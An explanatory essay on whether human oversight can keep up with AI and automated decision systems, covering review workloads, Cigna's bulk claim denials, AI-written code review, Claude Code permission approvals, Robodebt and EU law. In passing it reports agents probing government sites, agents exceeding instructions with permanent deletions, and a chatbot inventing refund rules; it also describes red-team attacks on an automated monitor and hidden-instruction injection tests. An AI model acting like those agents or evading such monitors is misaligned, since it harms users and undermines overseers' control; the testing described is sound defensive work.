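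Some people in the industry reply that companies should get the engineering right instead of slowing down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is a reasonable answer to problems a company has already found, but it is less convincing for problems like OpenAI's, where engineers took about two months to understand a warning sign they had seen.

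Another objection is that a slowdown only works if rivals join in. A company or country that pauses alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Amodei accepts much of this. He thinks democracies' perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far they can slow down, and that the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely. President Trump has rejected any slowdown. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026) reports his statement that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". Slower development would also delay useful work, such as finding the real security flaws that AI tools now report to curl.

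AI companies have since both released new models and paused training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Later that week, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another incident, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Within days, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

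On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including these three, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press notes in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI's pause is a real slowdown, but it came after an incident and didn't bind any other company.

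## How much of what AI systems do can people check?

Even when nothing is urgent, AI systems can act faster than people can check what they do. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 changes a day to its software and customer records, and a proper review of one change takes 15 minutes. Someone who reviews for six hours a day can check 24 changes, so the company needs 84 reviewers to check everything. If it has only ten and requires a signature on every change, each reviewer must sign 200 a day, which leaves 108 seconds for each.

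Signing everything keeps a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The ten reviewers could instead give 240 changes a full review and let the other 1,760 through unread. Full reviews would then cover 12% of the changes, so signing everything catches more faults only if reviewers find in 108 seconds more than 12% of what they would find in a full review. They can easily do that for misspelled names, but such a short look is almost no use for faults that can be found only by opening three other files.

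Anyone who sees the signature may also assume that someone checked the change properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

### What random checks can find

The rule for testing agents also applies to random checks. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of changes, about 3/p checks give a 95% chance of including at least one faulty change. For the company with ten reviewers, that means:

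| Fault occurs once in | Random checks needed | Time for ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 changes | 300 | just over a day |
| 1,000 changes | 3,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10,000 changes | 30,000 | 125 days |
| 1,000,000 changes | 3 million | 12,500 days |

While the reviewers do 3,000 checks, the agents make 25,000 changes, about 25 of them faulty. The reviewers can expect to find three of the faults, and the other 22 take effect. Every row in the table gives the same result, because a rarer fault takes proportionally longer to find. Whether 22 is acceptable depends on how much harm each fault does and whether the faults have a common cause. If they do, the company can use one example to search for the rest.

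These figures assume that a reviewer recognises every fault they look at. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many checks.

The company could also choose which changes to review. Suppose software can pick out 200 changes a day that contain 80% of the faults. Reviewing those would catch far more faults than reviewing 240 at random, and would leave time for 40 random checks among the other 1,800. If one change in 1,000 is faulty overall, only about one in 4,500 of those 1,800 is faulty. At 40 checks a day, it would take most of a year to have a 95% chance of including a faulty one. If the software gradually got worse at picking out risky changes, the company might not notice for months.

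Random checks are therefore a good way to find out whether a system needs fixing, though they are poor at stopping individual mistakes. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight. Their example is a designer who monitors an AI system over many tasks and eventually retrains it. By contrast, a radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-written report is overseeing the system in real time.

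### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a theory of which work people will check. It compares two costs for every task in an economy. In the simplest version of the model, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, so it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify the result is

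w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the delay before the truth about the result shows, and S is the expert's experience. For example, suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience of 10, in arbitrary units. If the truth shows after five hours, verification costs $50. If it takes 2,000 hours, about a year of work, verification costs $20,000.

A task is cheap to automate if a machine does it for less than a person's wage. It is affordable to verify if the check costs less than the most that anyone will pay for it, which the paper calls the verification budget. That gives four zones:

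| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top row, but not from the right column to the left. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the "measurability gap" to grow. This gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. If the first share rises from 40% to 90% while the second stays at 50%, the gap grows from −10 to 40 percentage points.

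The gap can mislead because it compares two totals. If half of all tasks are cheap to automate and half are affordable to verify, the gap is zero. But people can afford to check everything the machines do if those halves are the same tasks, and none of it if they don't overlap. The paper acknowledges this, and treats the size of the runaway risk zone as the real source of danger.

Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to become more expensive. People gain experience partly by doing routine work, which machines are taking over. In their model, experience eventually becomes proportional to the hours people spend on routine work and practice. Halving those hours therefore halves experience, which doubles the cost of every check if wages stay the same. Hiring more experienced people may not lower the cost. If someone with twice the experience earns three times as much, each of their checks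 costs 50% more.

This theory is untested and depends on assumptions that may not hold. In the formula, the cost of a check is proportional to the delay before the outcome is known, but an engineer can find a flaw in a bridge design in an afternoon, even if the bridge would take 20 years to fall down. Catalini and colleagues argue that the verifier is liable for the result throughout the delay. That makes more sense for an investor with money at stake than for an employee who signs off a change and leaves for another job the next year.

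In the model's basic version, computing power also lowers the cost of doing work but not the cost of checking it. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) summarises this by saying that biology fixes the time a person needs to check. But software that runs tests and finds the relevant files reduces the time a reviewer needs, and the paper itself allows for better monitoring to shorten the delay. The gap widens only if automation gets cheaper faster than verification does, which seems likely for many tasks but would need to be measured.

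### Health claims at 1.2 seconds each

The idea of a verification budget also applies to a case that began long before today's language models. Former executives of the American health insurer Cigna told ProPublica that rejecting a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a doctor would normally review it. Many tests cost no more than that, so it was cheaper to pay low-value claims without checking them.

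Cigna introduced a system called PXDX, which compares each test or procedure with a list of the illnesses Cigna will pay to have it used for. The system flags claims that don't match, and company doctors sign the denials in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 75,000 hours if they had spent 15 minutes on each claim.

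Cigna's savings depended on not reviewing each claim closely. When it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. If reviewing each denial had cost $200, the review would have cost more than the denial saved.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The company declined to explain further. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that they had used the system to reject claims quickly, and one said rejecting 50 took ten seconds.

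The documents are good evidence of how little time the doctors spent, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. A list of approved tests might be right most of the time, and a doctor's signature would then add little except the appearance of medical judgment. The list was wrong about one patient, himself a doctor, whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary.

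Few patients appeal denials, so the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of accuracy. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a denial from PXDX, its system for reviewing claims. Across American insurers, patients appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to PBS.

### A company that doubled its output

At Cigna, the system spared doctors from examining claims. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where reviewers had more to read because their colleagues were producing more. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before the company adopts them.

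The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing about twice as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled around 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number had risen 3.1-fold, because there were also more developers, but the number of people reviewing had risen only 1.5-fold. Reviews changed as follows:

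| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the "before" figures describe early 2025, the number of pull requests that received a human comment rose by about two thirds, because the total grew 3.1-fold while the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number they approved without commenting.

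Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have been good replacements. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, so fewer careful readers could also mean fewer reversals. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain later. Their results rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but quality could still be declining slowly.

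AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to adoption than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company had many new programs, where AI helped most, and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so output may rise less at other companies, which would put less strain on their reviewers.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, show similar gaps in review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Agents wrote 72% of the comments that were left. Someone may have read the code without commenting, so at most 61% of the pull requests went unread.

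Reviewers don't necessarily treat AI's code more leniently than a person's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

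People may have more to discuss when they review AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company, although AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments.

### Approving almost everything

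A coding agent can ask its user for permission before each command. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule to let some commands run without asking, often one broad enough to allow practically anything. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session.

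A high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a careful user should approve 97% of all requests. To test whether people notice a harmful request, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which didn't run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, in which an AI system reviews each command in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

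Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. But it could also be boredom, because the experiment didn't test whether people would have refused the same command from a human colleague. Some of the decline may also reflect who was still being tested, since people who click through requests without reading them probably reach the 50th sooner.

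The testers had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. People protecting their own files might well do better than 13.6%, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for low stakes to explain all of it. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default in its own product.

The psychologist Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a similar effect in his own experiments. People relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them think. When it later gave wrong advice, those who had relied on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola gives no figures, so the article supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

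Asking AI systems to explain themselves is a common remedy. According to Spatola, a Stanford analysis found that explanations reduce overreliance on AI only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task and the person has a reason to look closely. A reviewer with 108 seconds may not have time to read one.

It may help to ask people fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users approve nearly every command, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about what the user wants rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. If the company's 2,000 daily changes came from 100 plans, and each plan took 15 minutes to review, the company would need five reviewers instead of 84. The reviewers would still need a way to check whether the agents had followed the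 plans.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

Some results take far less effort to check than to produce. Someone who divides 16,016,003 by each prime number in turn needs 551 divisions to find that it is 4,001 × 4,003. Anyone can then confirm the answer with one multiplication, without knowing how the first person found it. Similarly, software can check a Lean proof that took an AI model 15 hours to find. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification, and argue that people can use such results safely even if they don't understand the system that produced them.

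Software is partly like this. Bun is a program that runs and packages code written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. Its creator, Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig, but he was tired of Bun's crashes and wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. He recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that he did much of the work with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

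Bun's original code was 535,496 lines long without comments. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it by hand, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. He spent about three hours preparing with Claude before any coding began, and planned to give the experiment a week. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that the process included trial runs and adversarial review, in which agents look for faults in other agents' work.

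Reading the result would have taken much longer than that. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,070 hours, or nearly 180 six-hour days, to read a program of just over half a million lines. Testing is much faster, and a program translated from one programming language to another is unusually easy to test because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Software can run both programs on the same input and compare the results thousands of times an hour. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a program the computer can run, also catches many memory errors before anyone uses the program.

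Such tests can show that the two versions behave alike in the situations someone thought to test. They can't cover every situation, because a program with only 30 on/off settings has over a billion combinations. If the old program had a mistake that nobody had noticed, a perfect copy has it too. Comparing outputs also reveals little about whether the new code has security holes that only an attacker would look for, or whether its maintainers can understand it.

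Real use provides further evidence. Versions of Claude Code released since 17 June 2026 run on the new Bun, and Sumner says that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux but "otherwise, barely anyone noticed". Willison found in his own copy of Claude Code a version of Bun that was not yet on general release, which supports the claim that Anthropic was already using it. Large numbers of users would soon have run into any common crash, but they would be less likely to notice a rare error that produced a slightly wrong result.

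The tests and the months of use are therefore good evidence that the translation mostly worked. They are weaker evidence about how well AI would write a new program of the same size, because there is no old version to compare it with and people may disagree about what it should do.

### AI reviewers

Where no simple test exists, an institution can use AI systems as reviewers. An AI reviewer can look at all 2,000 daily changes, and its work doesn't get worse after the fiftieth. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that the same approach could help people oversee governments. A recent revision of the American limit on fine-particle pollution took three years to change one number, and officials had to process 700,000 public comments. Spending five minutes on each comment would take over 58,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work for one person.

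Caputo suggests that courts, legislators and the public could use AI to question such records at a much lower marginal cost. He also expects that one audit of an AI system could often cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. He says these proposals would need testing in each area of government.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problems caused by large amounts of AI-written code. It suggests that software developers may turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to read. Using AI reviewers also adds some reading, since 89% of the developers surveyed check whether AI's comments on a pull request are valid.

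Different AI models also tend to make the same mistakes, as earlier tests on exam questions showed. If an AI reviewer shares the author's misunderstanding, it will approve the resulting fault, and running more copies of the reviewer won't help. Suppose 1,000 changes are faulty, and 200 of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares. Each copy independently catches 90% of the other 800 faults and none of the 200. One copy would then miss about 280 faults, two would miss about 208, and adding more copies would never bring the number below 200.

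| Method | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Ten people fully review a random 12% of changes | 120 |
| One AI reviewer checks everything | 720 |
| Two copies of the AI reviewer | 792 |
| Ten copies of the AI reviewer | 800 |
| One AI reviewer, then people review a random 12% of what it approves | about 754 |

These numbers are invented and assume that the people catch every fault in the changes they read. Even with a serious blind spot, the AI reviewer catches six times as many faults as the ten people. As a second check, another copy of the AI reviewer would catch 72 more faults, and the people would catch about 34 more. But neither that copy nor any later one would reveal the misunderstanding they all share. The people would find about 24 examples of it, enough to realise that something was wrong.

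Catalini and colleagues warn that AI review can create false confidence. In their model, a company that uses AI to check AI seems to be verifying more of its work while undetected errors accumulate. They assume that shared errors are a large problem but do not measure how large. The closest thing to a test is the company studied by He and colleagues, where the rate of reversals stayed flat. That is some evidence against a disaster, but the rate would not include undetected errors.

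People can also miss what an AI system misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers refused only six of those, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the check caught. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognize as dangerous. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89% to only 89.6%.

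Attackers can also search for blind spots. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the automated check with invented examples of harmful behaviour by an agent. Anthropic used some of these examples to strengthen the check, and its miss rate across the full set fell from 12% to 7%. The check also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so the improvement did not come only from memorising the examples it was given.

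Another of Anthropic's results is only weak evidence that the automated check works. The company paid for an outside test in which web pages and files contained hidden instructions meant to trick an agent into leaking data or committing fraud. With the automated check turned on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the automated check had almost nothing left to stop.

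Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If 1% of the company's 2,000 daily changes are of that kind, one reviewer can spend the full 15 minutes on each.

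## Who answers for decisions made in bulk?

When a harmful decision gets past the reviewers, someone has to answer to the person it harmed. Accountability means that someone must explain the decision, someone must correct it if it is wrong, and whoever was at fault can face a sanction. If a benefits office wrongly stops a claimant's payments, an official should be able to tell her why, a referee should be able to restore the money, and a careless manager should face a possible fine or dismissal.

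Each part of answering for a decision takes human time in every case, however cheaply the office made the decision. To explain the decision, an official has to find out which facts the software used. A referee has to hear the claimant's evidence, which may not be in any file. Before anyone punishes the manager, an investigator has to establish what the manager knew, and the manager must have a chance to reply.

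Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* defines "accountability lag" as the growing gap between how fast AI expands consequential action and how fast institutions can govern it. As a test, the essay suggests asking which accountability mechanisms would grow with an AI system if its use increased a hundredfold.

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year, people dispute 2% of them, and each dispute takes three hours of staff time. The disputes take 600 hours a year, less than a third of one employee's time. If the office makes a million decisions a year, the disputes take 60,000 hours, the work of about 30 full-time employees. If it still has one person for this work, it can hear about one dispute in 30.

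The essay also uses elasticity, a concept from economics, to describe how much an institution's capacity to explain and correct its decisions grows as it makes more of them. With an elasticity of 0.2, capacity rises by about 2% for every 10% rise in decisions. At the same elasticity, an institution that made 100 times as many decisions would have only two and a half times the capacity.

Not every part of oversight has to grow with the number of decisions, though. An engineer with the authority to switch off a system can stop a million decisions as easily as 10,000, and one repair to a faulty rule fixes every future case. Oversight lags most for people the system has already harmed, such as those accused through MiDAS in Michigan.

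### Is there always someone to blame?

People usually hold someone responsible only for what they could foresee and control. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this condition fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, because neither their makers nor their operators can predict everything they will do. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

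The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". Suppose a robot kills soldiers who have surrendered, and nobody ordered or expected it to. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* summarises the objection that neither the programmers, the commanders nor the machine would be morally responsible, which leaves nobody to punish.

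*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that people who suffer a wrong often want the wrongdoer to suffer for it. A robot is not a suitable target, so they may find a scapegoat instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person most likely to become one a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. A reviewer who must sign 200 changes a day could easily become one.

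Several writers think the gap is smaller than this, or doesn't exist. Kraaijeveld's *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* argues that the wish for retribution can't justify punishing anyone when a robot causes harm and no human is clearly to blame. The philosopher Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that technology creates any responsibility gap, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of entity.

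Negligence law offers the most practical answer. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that a defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Companies now know from published incidents that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and do permanent damage, so a company that deploys one can't defend itself by saying nobody predicted this particular deletion.

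Courts have also treated an AI system as its owner's tool. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer made-up refund rules. The airline tried to avoid paying by claiming that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal ruled against the airline.

These replies work better for compensation than for blame. A law can require a company to pay for its agent's mistakes even if every employee was careful, much as the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for a bite. If nobody could have prevented what Sparrow's robot did, making the army pay would not make a commander guilty of murder. This gap in blame matters much less for benefit claims and refunds, where most victims mainly want their money back, than it does in war.

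Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that links every agent to a person or company. They are promoting their own design, but the problem is real, because a victim who can't find out whose agent did the damage has nobody to sue.

### Sanctions for a system with nothing to lose

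Someone who earns $40 an hour must work 100 hours to pay a $4,000 fine. A year in prison takes a fortieth of a 40-year career. People are careful partly because they want to avoid such losses.

An AI system owns no money and has no career to lose. If its operator switches it off, the operator loses the revenue, and can start an identical copy the next day unless someone prevents it. Developers can train a model with penalties for bad actions, which may make later bad actions less likely, as a sanction can. But this training doesn't compensate anyone, and it would hardly satisfy the wish for retribution that Danaher describes.

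A sanction can impose a loss only on a person or a company, and it prevents harm only if whoever bears it could have acted differently. Firing the reviewer who had 108 seconds for each change would probably lead the next reviewer to reject more changes at random. Fining the executive who set the quota is more likely to change it.

### Robodebt and the missing officer

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

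The welfare department had long compared the earnings people reported to it with those their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a difference only as a reason to look further. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, require the employer to give details of the payments.

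Robodebt removed that officer from most cases. Software prompted the person to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply or give details the software accepted, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, and calculated a debt. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

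The averaging was wrong for anyone with irregular work, because welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would average her income over the year and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. It might then bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

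She then had to prove the software wrong. The department was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance section's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

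An officer could use legal powers to get payroll records, while a former employee had to ask for them as a favour. If the roughly 381,000 people who eventually got refunds had each spent five hours on their debts, the total would be 1.9 million hours, or almost 24 working lives. The five hours are a guess, but the true number, whatever it was, didn't appear in the department's budget. The department also saved less of its own time than it had planned. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

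### How the errors lasted four years

All three parts of accountability failed. The debt notices didn't explain how the software calculated the debt. People who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won, because some of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department then recalculated those people's debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so other people with the same problem couldn't learn from them.

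In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. An outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in 2018, and the government left the firm's advice in draft. The government gave way in November 2019, after two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court.

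The Australian government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts that the Royal Commission put at A$1.751 billion. That figure probably includes the refunded debts, because a Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the Robodebt scheme had raised a total of A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

Compensation for the harm itself took longer. People who joined a class action shared about A$112 million in 2022. A court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The lawyers expect to start making fixed payments in October 2026. Payments for individual assessments should start in mid-2028, well over a year later, because each person's circumstances must be considered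 separately. The settlement also sets aside up to A$60 million to administer the payments.

### Who was held responsible

The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 958,000 documents. It referred some officials to other bodies for investigation.

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees, investigated 16 people and found that 12 of them had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Only the four who still worked for the government received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. The others had resigned or retired. It was unclear whether the law allowed inquiries into former heads of departments, so the government had to amend it in August 2024, according to the Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*.

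The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017. The Commission didn't refer either for prosecution, because important admissions they had made couldn't be used as evidence in a criminal court. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised the proposal's development.

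Robodebt is poor evidence for the kind of gap Matthias described, because its software didn't learn. The Royal Commission's report, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, describes a rigid system of business rules. Officials could foresee the errors, and some of them did. Having humans to blame was still not enough to bring timely accountability, because people concealed legal advice, two departments shared the responsibility, and most of those harmed had neither the information nor the time to fight.

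The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, explanations in plain language, and a body to audit such systems. It also recommended that departments publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Publishing them takes little effort for the number of people it could help. One expert who noticed the income averaging in a published rule could have exposed the problem for everyone, whereas each recipient saw only an unexplained debt.

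### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

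Some GDPR protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a human. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that a person may lose these protections if a human had some vague role in their case. The paper goes a little too far in suggesting that no GDPR protection would remain, since people can ask to see their personal data whether or not a human took part. But people have the right to learn about the logic of a decision only if it was automated.

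The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her only general information and argued that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision, and the bank could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

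The ruling doesn't settle how strongly a bank must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. A court couldn't judge this only from how often the bank's decisions agree with the score. It would also have to look at how long the bank's staff spend on a case and what they see besides the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used for credit scoring and public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer.

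These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Can human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that oversight rules can do harm. The rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he found little evidence that they can. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm, appoint someone to supervise it and blame that person when it fails. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he says such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". Without the overseer, the agency might have had to fix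 the algorithm or abandon it.

Wilson and colleagues add evidence from a survey of more than 100 studies in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two did alone, especially when the task was to make a decision. Results tended to be worse when the AI alone outperformed the person than when the person alone outperformed the AI. So as models improve, adding a human may more often reduce accuracy.

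But the survey's standard is high. If an AI system is right 90% of the time, a person 80%, and the two together 85%, the combination counts as a loss even though it beats the person. A person can also gather more facts, as well as judge the ones already given. Robodebt's software could never have got the right answer from an annual income figure, but the officer it replaced could ask the employer for another document.

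Another answer to Green is that a badly designed oversight duty should be rewritten. An overseer who has 15 minutes, access to the file and the power to change the result is very different from a doctor who signs off a denial in 1.2 seconds, as happened at Cigna. Article 14 at least requires oversight to be effective, and the SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to rely on a human who has no real role in the decision.

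Green doesn't want to leave algorithms unsupervised either. He proposes that an agency first be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight will work. This seems right, and because the agency pays for the evidence once per system, the cost doesn't rise with the number of cases. But a test before launch can miss later problems, so the agency would need to repeat it after any major change to the software or the reviewers' workload.

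### When liability deters a harmful action

Suppose an agent's action earns its operator 5 cents and has a 0.1% chance of doing $100 of harm to someone else. The expected harm is 10 cents, so if the operator always had to pay for the harm, it would lose 5 cents per action on average and would stop.

In practice the operator pays only when a victim notices the harm, finds out who caused it and successfully makes a claim. If a share e of harms leads to full payment, the operator's expected profit in cents is

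5 − 10e.

This is positive whenever e is below one half. Full liability therefore deters the action only if victims recover their losses in more than half of cases. For a million actions, which harm 1,000 people on average, the results are:

| Share of harms paid for | Operator pays | Operator's profit | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | −$50,000 | none |
| 50% | $50,000 | none | $50,000 |
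| 10% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $49,000 | $99,000 |

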